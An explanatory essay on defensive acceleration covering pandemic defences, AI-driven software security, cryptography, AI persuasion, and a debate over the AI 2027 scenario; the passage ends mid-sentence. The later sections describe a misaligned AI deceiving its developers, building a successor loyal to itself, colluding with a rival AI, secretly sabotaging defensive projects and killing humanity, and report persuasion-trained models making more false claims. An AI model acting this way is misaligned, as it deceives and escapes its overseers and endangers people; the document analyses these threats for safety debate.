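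If people gave up acceleration, they would lose the benefits of new technology, and whoever cheated most would get ahead. Buterin accepts that limits on nuclear weapons have worked so far, but he doubts that such restraint can last forever. Nielsen is more hopeful, because people have given up asbestos, leaded fuel and CFCs even though these products were very profitable. But giving up advanced AI might make a country fall behind its rivals in military power, which banning asbestos did not.

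AI safety researchers argued to Buterin that superintelligence might be only six years away, so people would not have time to build all these defences and would also have to slow the dangerous work. He called this the most compelling argument against his first essay. In 2025 he responded with ideas for legal liability and a temporary limit on computing hardware. His position on AI therefore came to include possibly slowing its development, which the name "defensive acceleration" does not suggest.

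Nielsen worries mainly about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could kill most people. He finds defensive acceleration very sensible if none exist. But if some do, he thinks the only sensible protection is never to discover them, and Buterin has no plan for ensuring that.

### A route to superintelligence

The four kinds of defence could keep people safe from many attacks and still leave them with no say in a world run by machines. Buterin therefore has a separate proposal for superintelligence. He opposes having one world organisation build it, because people don't seem to trust anyone with that much power. He also doubts that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check, because the strongest might pull ahead by improving itself. Even if the systems did balance one another, humans might still be no more than their pets.

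He would instead bring people and machines closer together in stages. Developers would first build AI as a tool that people direct, rather than as an agent that works alone. For example, an artist and an AI could take turns improving a picture, instead of the AI producing all of it from one request. Another proposal, the Open Agency Architecture, would divide planning, carrying out plans and interpreting information among separate components, with people giving feedback in between.

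The next stage would use virtual reality, sensors that read muscle signals, and brain–computer interfaces, which pass signals directly between a brain and a machine. Buterin thinks such interfaces could cut the time for each exchange from seconds to milliseconds. Eventually the superintelligence would be a close combination of people and machines. He admits that the later stages "get weird", since they might include biological improvements to the brain and copies of human minds running on computers.

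He sees safety benefits in this route because an AI that receives human feedback at every step has less need to make high-level plans by itself. The route also gives developers something profitable to build, whereas people who worry about AI often just tell them to stop.

But the plan conflicts with his own argument that competition favours systems in which humans play a lesser role. If an AI thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, it can do nearly 17 hours' worth of human thinking while the person thinks for one minute. A brain–computer interface would transmit the person's answer faster without speeding up their thinking. A company could therefore work faster by leaving people out, unless people could also speed up their brains, which is among the most distant parts of the plan.

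Developers have already moved away from the first stage by selling agents that do long jobs alone, while human brains have not changed. Buterin's plan might still work if laws or customers kept people in charge for long enough, but technical progress by itself seems to be reducing human control.

Nielsen has a different objection, which is that technology gives power to the people who make it. Anyone may change an open-source web browser, but very few people have the skill or time, so nearly everyone accepts what the developers provide. The same would be true of a brain implant, with much more at stake. A superintelligent assistant might rewrite the software on request, but Nielsen expects this to help only a little, because describing exactly what one wants is a difficult skill.

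Buterin acknowledges that merging with machines could be irreversible, give powerful people further advantages and let others read or alter people's thoughts. For these reasons he wants an open-source movement that specialises in security, rather than private companies, to lead the work. Outsiders could then inspect the software for hidden controls. The software could still be hacked, so the safety of merging would depend on how well the cyber defences he proposes work.

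### Who pays for defence?

Buterin's 2023 essay doesn't explain how to make safety more profitable, which Nielsen considers a fundamental gap. Safety is often a public good, which means people benefit whether or not they pay. For example, a vaccine also protects the recipient's neighbours, but the manufacturer can't charge them. Nielsen notes that the makers of Covid vaccines kept almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

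Buterin's preference for open technology makes the problem harder, because competitors can copy whatever a company publishes. He conceded in 2025 that the leading projects in most of his fields were proprietary. He wants to find better ways to pay for public goods, including quadratic funding, which he helped develop. Under this method, a central fund tops up donations so that each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project that gets $1 from each of a hundred people receives $10,000 in total, provided the fund has enough money, while a project that gets $100 from one person receives only $100.

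The method favors broad support over wealth, but it also favors popular projects. In one round for projects connected to Ethereum, some of the largest payments went to Twitter influencers. Essential software that few people notice can receive nothing. Buterin proposed letting donors pay to reduce a project's funding, but many people hated the idea. In his newer method, "deep funding", jurors compare two projects at a time and say how much each contributed to a particular result. Competing AI models estimate the remaining comparisons, and the models whose estimates best match the jurors' answers get the most weight.

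Some of the first money came from a windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency that had started as a joke. Buterin received the coins in 2021 and used them to fund CryptoRelief and Balvi. CryptoRelief's share was then worth about $1 billion on paper, and it later returned $100 million for the kind of research that Balvi supports. CryptoRelief began with emergency Covid aid in India and moved on to medical research there. Balvi funds work on air filtering, cheap tests, vaccines and early detection of epidemics, and insists that the results be open source. This dependence on one donor's windfall fits awkwardly with Buterin's hopes for decentralised funding.

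The start-up investor Entrepreneurs First runs def/acc, a programme for founders of defensive technology companies. 80,000 Hours directed listeners to it when introducing its interview with Buterin. Such programmes can attract people and money that charities could not, but investors want a return, which gives founders a reason to keep their technology private. The name "def/acc" refers only to defence and acceleration.

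Ethereum's developers make up much of the community around defensive acceleration. Their 2024 conference included *d/acc Discovery Day*, with sessions on pandemics, security, public debate, brain technology, longer lives and decentralised AI. According to *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision* (2026), Buterin has since rejected the suggestion to simply "work on AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He would rather build tools for using AI privately, making payments between AI systems, checking software with AI's help and extending human judgement through markets and voting.

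### Verdon's objection

Effective accelerationists ("e/acc") think that choosing among technologies in this way is a mistake. Guillaume Verdon, who runs the computing company Extropic and promotes the movement under the name Beff Jezos, debated Buterin in 2026 about whether anyone can or should steer AI and how to keep it from concentrating power. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published the debate as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

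Verdon bases much of his general case on thermodynamics. He has long argued that life and civilisation grow by capturing more energy, and that free competition finds better uses for intelligence than central planners can. On this view, anyone who tries to steer AI will slow that growth and gain dangerous power over everyone else.

The argument from physics does not help much with the question of human survival. AI systems that had replaced people could also capture large amounts of energy, so growth could continue with no humans left to benefit. The argument about power is a bigger problem for Buterin because he shares the fear behind it. He can answer that funding vaccines and secure software does not force anyone to stop building other things.

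That answer does not cover delay. According to Coinlive, Buterin said in the debate that it would be safer for AGI to arrive in eight years than in four. He argued that more computing power cannot speed up the kinds of progress that require taking people's involvement and circumstances seriously. Four more years could give defenders time to repair software and prepare for pandemics, though attackers would have the same extra time. But if developers refused to wait, someone would need enough power to make them.

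## How well do defences against disease, hacking and manipulation work?

Many of the defences that Buterin wants to speed up work well in tests, but few people have them yet. Cleaning indoor air would slow almost any airborne disease, but most buildings have no special equipment for it. AI finds flaws in software much faster than people repair them. Defences against manipulation are the least developed, partly because people disagree about what counts as manipulation.

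### Cleaning the air

A portable air filter catches airborne particles, including those that carry viruses, in a dense mat of fibres. In a room where the air mixes well, doubling the flow of clean air halves the number of germs people breathe in, which roughly halves their risk of infection if the dose is small. Evidence from real buildings is less clear. In late 2020, schools in the American state of Georgia that had improved their ventilation had 39% fewer Covid cases than schools that had not, but the schools with better ventilation may also have been more careful in other ways. A randomised trial in Australian nursing homes compared working filters with dummy ones in the bedrooms of 135 residents. Residents caught fewer respiratory infections with the working filters, but the difference could have been due to chance. Filters in bedrooms also can't prevent infections that residents catch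 in shared spaces such as the dining room.

Far-ultraviolet lamps can disinfect air while people are in the room. Their light, with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, damages germs but hardly gets through the dead outer layer of human skin. When researchers in Britain kept releasing bacteria into a room-sized chamber, the lamps lowered the amount in the air by up to 98%. Ventilation would have had to replace the chamber's air 184 times an hour to do as well, and a hospital isolation room typically has about 12 air changes an hour.

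Trials that counted illness instead of germs have found smaller or less certain effects. During a measles epidemic in Philadelphia in 1941, about 13% of susceptible children caught it in classrooms with an older kind of ultraviolet lamp, compared with 54% in classrooms without one. Later school trials were disappointing, probably in part because the children also met on buses and at home. A recent trial of ultraviolet lamps in the shared areas of Australian nursing homes found no clear benefit in its main comparison and about 12% fewer infections in a secondary one. Far-ultraviolet lamps also produce a little ozone, which can irritate the lungs, so rooms still need fresh air.

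Masks have had larger trials. In Norway, researchers asked half of some 4,600 adults to wear surgical masks in public for two weeks. About 8.9% of the mask group reported a respiratory infection, compared with 12.2% of the others, a reduction of roughly a quarter. The participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced what they reported. In Bangladesh, a campaign covering hundreds of villages raised the share of people wearing masks from 13% to 42% and cut confirmed Covid cases with symptoms by about 9%. The effect was modest, but most people in those villages still wore no mask.

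### How partial measures add up

Measures that each work only partly can stop an epidemic when combined. Suppose one infected person would normally infect five others. If clean air halves that number and masks cut the rest by 30%, each case leads to 5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.75 new ones. To stop the outbreak growing, other measures would have to prevent 43% of the remaining infections, bringing new infections per case down to 1.

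The table shows the effect of this over ten rounds of infection, starting with one person. If each round takes five days, that is fifty days.

| Measures | New infections per case | People infected in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | about 9.8 million |
| Clean air | 2.5 | about 9,500 |
| Clean air and masks | 1.75 | about 270 |
| Clean air, masks and a further 43% cut | 1 | 1 |

The assumption about clean air is the optimistic one. If only 70% of infections happened in buildings with filters or lamps, the equipment would have to prevent 71% of those infections to halve the total. The 30% for masks is close to the Norwegian result, but achieving it would require most people to wear them.

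The last 43% could come from tests, sick people staying at home, or a vaccine. A vaccine that prevented 60% of infections would have to reach about 71% of people, and it would have to arrive in time. With no measures, the fourteenth round of infections, after ten weeks, would in theory infect six billion people, so the disease would run out of people to infect before anyone had a vaccine. With clean air and masks, about 73,000 people would catch it in the twentieth round, a hundred days after the start. That outbreak would be serious, but a vaccine could still save nearly everyone.

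### Early warning and fast vaccines

Sewage can reveal a disease before doctors notice it. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and the health service offered an extra dose of vaccine to every child in the city aged one to nine. In San Diego, sewage samples revealed new variants of the Covid virus up to two weeks before tests on patients did.

Both programmes were looking for a virus they already knew. Finding an unfamiliar one requires sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample. Most of that material comes from harmless bacteria, so laboratories have to read an enormous amount of it to detect a rare virus. Sewage testing also can't identify who is infected, and billions of people live in homes without sewers.

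Vaccines have become much faster to make. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid virus on 11 January 2020, and the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March. Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the genome appeared. Trials and manufacturing took up nearly all of that time. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, wants to cut it to a hundred days by preparing designs, trial sites and factories in advance. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that meeting that target for Covid would have prevented about eight million more deaths by the end of 2021.

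Defenders are better equipped against natural diseases than at any time in history, but someone who releases a disease deliberately still has the advantage, because they can choose the time and place and release several germs at once. Air filters trap particles no matter which germ they carry, so they work even before anyone has identified the germ, and an attacker can't easily design a germ that gets through. However, the attacker could choose a germ that spreads by food or touch instead.

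Schools could install portable filters within weeks for a few hundred dollars a classroom, but rebuilding ventilation takes years. Office owners pay for clean air, but most of the benefit goes to workers, their families and hospitals, so owners buy too little of it. Governments pay for vaccines that can be developed quickly, but they lose interest between epidemics. The United States spent more than $10 billion on Covid vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. In August 2025 its health department cancelled 22 projects worth nearly $500 million on mRNA vaccines, the type scientists can redesign fastest.

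### AI that finds flaws

Computer security has changed faster than any other kind of defence. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ended its two-year AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams used automatic systems to search 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted.

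A much larger effort began in April 2026, when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. It gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain essential software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. The aim was to let defenders search their own code for flaws before attackers had a model as good, the kind of head start that defensive acceleration calls for. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in June.

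By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws found through Glasswing between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic thinks the true effect is at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check this, because the partners keep most of the details private until users have installed the repairs. That is normal practice in computer security, but it means the company that runs the project also controls the main evidence for it. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected to having to take Anthropic's word for it and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

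### Why repairs lag behind

Anthropic's findings are easier to check for open-source software, because the company keeps a public ledger of the flaws it finds there. Anyone may use and change this software, and volunteers maintain much of it. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed the ledger since it appeared. The table gives figures from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

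| Open-source flaws | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as found by AI | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

In eight weeks, the AI reported nearly 12,000 more flaws, and 15 repairs were added to the ledger. Garrity calls this a failure because only 0.6% of the findings have led to a recorded repair.

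That percentage is too harsh because it counts flaws that maintainers had not been told about and so could not fix. Anthropic had told them about roughly 5,100 flaws, of which about 4% were fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The ledger also omits some repairs. It listed 202 in September, when Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Even with both corrections, the great majority of known flaws remain open.

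The pace of repairs is limited by the people who must confirm that each flaw is real, judge how serious it is, write a repair and check that the repair breaks nothing. Anthropic says some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write repairs. In October the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and checked about 6,000 by hand, so it began offering maintainers a scanner whose results they check themselves. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program that transfers data on billions of devices, had assessed 25 of the reports he received. He judged that 19 were not security flaws and that the other six were minor.

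The AI also overstates how serious flaws are. Garrity found that, among the flaws in the ledger rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. AI can also write repairs, but The Hacker News cites work by two security companies showing that these repairs can introduce new weaknesses.

VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and doubts that the flaws were ever very dangerous. But the count would also be low if the project had succeeded and defenders had repaired dangerous flaws before attackers found them.

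Companies that own their code do much better than volunteers at repairing flaws. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a similar tool to business customers, those customers used it to repair more than 2,100 flaws. Their programmers could change the code at once, and their employers paid them to do it.

### Days to attack, months to repair

A security fix protects nobody until users install it. Publishing one also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Attackers now act quickly. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation begins within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). It also found that attackers exploited the more serious flaws within three days on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates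 Q3*).

Defenders take far longer. The ratings company Moody's found that the median time to repair a flaw that attackers are known to use was 87 days (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Verizon found that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws of this kind they had detected, and that repairs were getting slower (Sultan, 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*). The companies studied different samples, so their figures aren't exactly comparable, but attackers clearly have weeks to use a known flaw before it is repaired.

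AI is adding to the work of patching software. Microsoft repaired a record 1,413 flaws in its October 2026 release (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*). This makes little difference to home users, who get all the repairs in one update. But a hospital may have to test that update on equipment it can't switch off, and some of its machines may be too old to receive updates.

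So far attackers have not needed much help from AI. It appeared in only 8% of the incidents that Rapid7 tracked, though the real share may be higher because investigators can't always tell whether an attacker used it. For now, a large software company with a good model probably has the advantage over anyone attacking its code, while a small hospital or an unpaid maintainer does not. This fits the offence–defence model in which extra searching for flaws first helps attackers and later helps defenders, except that here defenders are limited by their capacity to fix flaws rather than to search for them.

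The head start for defenders also creates a political problem, because Anthropic decides who counts as a defender. Under its verification programme, security staff can apply for three levels of access, and the company tested the safeguards at each level on 50 hacking tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 for users without approval, 46 at the lowest level of access and none at the middle level, The Hacker News reports. This gatekeeping may be the only way to help defenders first, but it is hard to reconcile with Buterin's condition that safety should not depend on concentrated power. DARPA's competition came closer to meeting that condition, because the teams published their systems for anyone to use.

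### Programs with a proof

Formal verification is a way to prevent software flaws instead of racing to fix them before attackers find them. A programmer states exactly what a program must do, then proves mathematically that the code always does it, and a computer checks every step of the proof. A valid proof rules out whole classes of flaw, so attackers cannot find them however hard they search.

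In 2009, researchers in Australia proved mathematically that the code of seL4, the small core of an operating system, matches its specification. DARPA later paid for a team to put seL4 in an unmanned helicopter and invited professional hackers to attack it. Even with access to part of the helicopter's computer, the hackers could not reach the flight controls.

Few programs are proved correct because the proofs take so much work. Proving about 8,700 lines of code correct took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, the 54 million lines in DARPA's competition would take about 124,000 person-years. AI that can prove famous theorems should greatly reduce this work, and that may turn out to be its most valuable contribution to defence. But somebody still has to state what the program should do, and a proof holds only if its assumptions about the machine are true. In 2018 researchers showed that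 most modern processors could leak secrets through tiny differences in timing, which many proofs about software had assumed could not happen.

### When a trusted defence weakens

Cryptography protects bank logins, private calls and the controls of power grids. Much of it depends on calculations that are easy to do but impractical to reverse. A large quantum computer, which exploits the physics of very small particles, could reverse the calculations behind most of the systems that strangers use to exchange secrets online. Nobody has built one that large. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalised replacements meant to withstand such a computer. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

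On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an attack on the mathematics behind these replacements. Its unreleased Claude models had found the attack, according to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026). An outside group of cryptographers had two weeks to examine the results before publication. They concluded, in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), that the attack is nowhere near practical. It needs a large quantum computer, and against today's keys it would take vastly more computation than older attacks that are themselves infeasible.

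The attack matters because it means longer keys, the usual remedy when an attack improves, would add much less safety than cryptographers had believed. Suppose, for illustration, that breaking a key of size n takes 2ⁿ steps. Doubling n from 1,000 to 2,000 then squares the attacker's work. The new attack belongs to a family in which the work grows much more slowly, for example as n raised to the power log₂ n. On that formula, the same doubling makes the attacker's work only about two million times greater. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but doesn't know whether any improvement will threaten real systems.

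Within two days, on 2 December, the NSA, America's electronic intelligence agency, issued a joint statement with two other US government offices. They wrote that discoveries by AI companies affect some cryptography in use but do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to it, and they urged industry to upgrade quickly. Eight companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, supported the advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (2026), a cryptographer said that such a warning from the NSA was quite rare.

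Government warnings about encryption caused some confusion. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) stressed that there is no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its new standards and asked organisations to adopt them faster. It also wants cryptographers to revisit their projections, because AI is quickly improving the tools for analysing codes.

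It still makes sense to hurry people towards the newer standards, even though their mathematics has just become weaker, because a far smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the older systems. An enemy can also record encrypted messages now and read them once such a computer exists. CIRG recommends combining two schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both, and building systems in which engineers can replace either scheme quickly. It would also like standards bodies to approve more varied designs, even if they run more slowly. This advice applies to defensive acceleration generally, because if everyone relies on the same defence, one discovery can weaken it everywhere at once. AI is making such discoveries more likely.

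Replacing cryptography takes years, because it is built into cards, cars and satellites as well as websites. An executive order in June 2026 moved the deadline for American federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and Google aims to finish in 2029 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Britain's targets run to 2035 (World Economic Forum, 2026). Each organisation pays for its own replacement. Large technology companies can afford it and will upgrade many of their customers automatically. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, which sells security products, expects the most trouble at essential services short of money or staff.

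### Can AI change people's minds?

A filter that removes pathogens or a proof that software is secure works regardless of what people think of it, but defences against manipulation have to influence what people believe. The same tools can spread false beliefs as well as true ones.

The largest experiments on AI persuasion, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political questions with one of 19 AI models, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and giving it better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added little. After this training, a small model that anyone can download persuaded people about as well as a much larger commercial one.

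The most persuasive models won people over by making many factual claims, but more of their claims were false. Their training rewarded answers that changed people's minds, and this made the models less accurate.

These effects were measured in people who were paid to talk to a chatbot about politics for several minutes. Most voters would not stay in such a conversation unpaid, so the experiments may overstate the danger of a political chatbot. They may also understate the danger of a companion or assistant that someone already consults every day, because that person would trust it and give it much more attention.

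AI can also correct false beliefs. In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello and colleagues asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, then responded to that evidence in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99% of a sample of the model's claims true. Psychologists had often assumed that facts don't change such believers' minds, perhaps because few people had tried to answer each believer's particular reasons.

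In later experiments by many of the same researchers, telling GPT-4o to argue for a conspiracy theory raised people's belief about as much as telling it to argue against one lowered it. A second, corrective conversation reversed the increase. Instructing the model to use only accurate information also largely prevented it, so truth gives defenders some advantage, but only when someone imposes that restriction.

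### Community Notes in practice

Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on the social network X when users from across the political spectrum approve them, has worked on a large scale for years. The notes are mostly reliable. Doctors and researchers who checked a sample of notes about Covid vaccines judged more than 97% of them entirely accurate.

The problem with notes is that they appear too slowly. Researchers who compared posts with and without notes found that people shared a post 46% less after a note appeared on it, but only about 12% less over the post's whole life. Dividing 12 by 46 suggests that about three quarters of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

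Most proposed notes never appear, because too few people on one side or the other approve of them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has often criticised X, studied 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. X had not shown the notes on 74% of them. The need for agreement makes the system weakest on the questions that divide people most. In July 2025 X began letting AI programs write notes, which could produce them faster, but people still rate the notes, and opponents must still agree before one appears.

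### Wei Dai's asymmetry

Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose early design for digital money influenced Bitcoin, argues that AI helps manipulators more than their targets. Training an AI to manipulate is simple because success is easy to measure. The trainer checks whether the target bought the product, changed their vote or accepted the belief, and rewards whatever worked. Training an AI to protect people is much harder, because the trainer needs correctly labelled examples of manipulation, and nobody can reliably tell manipulation from a good argument, since both change people's minds. Asking the targets doesn't help, because people who have been skilfully manipulated usually say that good reasons persuaded them.

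The British experiments fit the first half of Dai's argument very well, because a simple measure of opinion change was enough to train models to be more persuasive, even small ones.

The second half is strong on some questions and weak on others. A defender can check whether a claim about vaccines is true, and the conspiracy experiments suggest that holding an AI to accurate claims removes much of its power to mislead. Fraud is easier still to check, because a bank can find out whether a customer asked for a payment. Anthropic says one bank in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's e-mail account and made fake phone calls. But a speaker can also mislead people by choosing which true statements to mention. Questions of value, such as what a country owes to foreigners or whether an AI deserves rights, may have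 no agreed answer to train on. Dai fears that AI will speed up science, where researchers can test answers, more than it speeds up the thinking people need to handle what science produces.

Manipulators therefore have an advantage today, and it is larger in disputes about values or about which facts matter than in disputes where someone can check the facts quickly. Defences against manipulation are the fastest to deploy, because a platform or an AI company can change its software for everyone in a day. But few of these companies have a commercial reason to do so. Volunteers write the notes on X, and an assistant that warned its users about flattery and misleading arguments would sometimes have to warn them about the company that sells it.

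## Would these defences stop a hostile superintelligence?

People have so far used air filters, software repairs and fact-checking against natural diseases, criminals and propagandists. A hostile superintelligence could study these defences for weaknesses, and might even have designed them. In July 2025 Buterin argued that defence could still work against one, in response to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the AI Futures Project's scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, reposted Buterin's essay with detailed replies in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), and other researchers joined the discussion. Buterin accepted most of the scenario for the sake of argument and disputed only that the AI could easily wipe out humanity.

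### How humanity loses in the scenario

An imaginary American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its AI research. By September 2027 its model Agent-4 does this research better than any human and has aims of its own. Researchers find signs that it is deceiving them, but the evidence is ambiguous and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model. (In an alternative ending, the company slows down and humans stay in control.) Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company.

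Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, but the attack comes two and a half years later. At first people could probably still switch Agent-5 off, so it makes itself useful. It advises senior officials, manages the loss of jobs skilfully, and uses fear of China to gain control of weapons and factories. By the end of 2028 the new factories are producing a million robots a month. The leading Chinese AI, which is also misaligned, recognises what Agent-5 is doing and makes a deal with it. In 2029 both countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, believing this will keep the peace, but it serves only the aims of the two AIs. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen germs that spread quietly, makes them lethal with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

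Kokotajlo and colleagues compare forecasting such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. But they described the strategy in detail because their scenario would have been much less useful if they had only asserted that the AI would find a way to win. They date humanity's last plausible chance of keeping control to December 2027, thirty months before the germs kill anyone. A defence that only stopped the germs would therefore take effect after people had already lost power.

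### Stronger attackers, stronger defenders

Buterin mainly objects that only one side in the scenario gets stronger. In it, AI cures most diseases by 2029, yet a year later people have no better protection against germs than today. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then.

He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate test results that prompt infected people to isolate could cut it threefold, and stronger immune defences in the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold. In a population without immunity, each case of measles leads to between 12 and 18 more, so this would just about stop one of the most contagious diseases. The figure for air is generous, though. If filters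 and lamps only halved transmission, the total reduction would be ninefold, and each case of measles could still lead to up to two more.

Buterin relies on continuous genetic sequencing of environmental samples to catch germs that spread without symptoms. He admits his medical defences would not cover mosquito-sized drones or "mirror life", organisms made from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. But he thinks a good chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. This assumes the AI has more to lose from a failed attack than from waiting.

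Buterin expects computer security to favour defenders in the long run. At first, an attacker with the only superhuman tool for finding flaws would find many, but once everyone had such a tool, programmers would use it to check their code before release. His chart of falling error rates is weak evidence for this, because an AI research tool compiled the figures, which assume top-quality security methods. His better argument starts from the scenario's hundred million copies of a superintelligence, each thinking 2,400 times as fast as a human. If they could not secure the few systems that keep people alive, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario assumes. This is a good reason to think secure code is possible, but in the scenario those copies work for the attacker.

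To counter manipulation, Buterin wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them. Someone facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an analyser that was only slightly less intelligent. Taiwan's Message Checker app already checks links and rumours on users' phones. Buterin thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the crucial decisions, many of whom already consult several AIs. However, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that their scenario would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. An analyser that looked for psychological tricks might find none, because officials trust Agent-5 mainly for its excellent advice.

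Buterin adds that the defences work only if Consensus-1 doesn't control every local security force, can't hack them all at once, and doesn't control information so completely that nobody tries to resist. He prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down all the wolves, partly because a powerful AI could take over the central force doing the hunting. Kokotajlo replies that armoring the sheep isn't always possible. He gives the example of murder, where societies catch murderers because they can't make everyone impossible to kill.

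Kokotajlo also distinguished surviving an attack from winning a war. France might protect its power grid from superhuman hackers and still lose to an enormous robot army built in the United States and China. Buterin's defences might therefore prevent extinction but not permanent disempowerment. Kokotajlo conceded that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in the scenario.

### Who would build the defences?

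In the scenario, all the best AIs are on the same side. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in the discussion that these AIs would also develop the defensive technology. They could fail to produce whatever might stop them, or produce a poor version. Kokotajlo expects that OpenBrain and its AI would fund many impressive defensive projects, but not the ones that would work. Another commenter, Viliam, imagined an AI selling filters that stop every virus except one it has designed.

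Buterin suggests, as one example, that by 2030 people might wear a device that makes medicines and injects them as soon as it detects an infection or a poison. This example is even more worrying, because a misaligned AI that had designed the device could use it to kill the people wearing it, without needing germs.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, thinks people might detect such sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for fifty. An excellent idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be some evidence that the AI was holding back. The company could then train it to stop, which might also make it less misaligned.

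Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what an omission meant. He noted that OpenAI could do much more to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, but that its failure to do so had not convinced the public or Congress that its intentions were bad. Lukas Finnveden, another co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, answered that a company has far more power over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. He thought OpenBrain's staff could make a substantial difference if they all wanted good defences. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company that distrusted its AI, but he had imagined leaders who trusted it and were more worried about China and terrorists.

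OpenAI's slow response to its agents' message board in 2026 suggests that developers can be slow to become suspicious even when there is evidence. Davidson's test also works only for ideas that human experts can have. It might expose an AI slightly better than those experts, but it would be much less useful against one far ahead of them.

Demski objected more generally that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any that people can think of, so showing that its germs might fail would not show that humanity was safe. But this objection doesn't establish that a successful method exists, since it would apply however good the defences were. Kokotajlo agreed that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack if the preparation were organised by a rival company with an aligned superintelligence. Broad defences are more useful here than narrow ones, because a filter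 that traps every kind of particle, for example, would stop many attacks that nobody has thought of.

### A race measured in months

Kokotajlo fears that if the AIs defending people were six months behind the hostile one, they would lose. Davidson replied that six months "seems fine", because a takeover and the physical work of defence would both take years. A simple model helps to show what they disagree about. Suppose a hostile AI becomes superintelligent and starts preparing an attack. A friendly rival reaches the same level some months later, and then has to build and install defences. The defence holds if:

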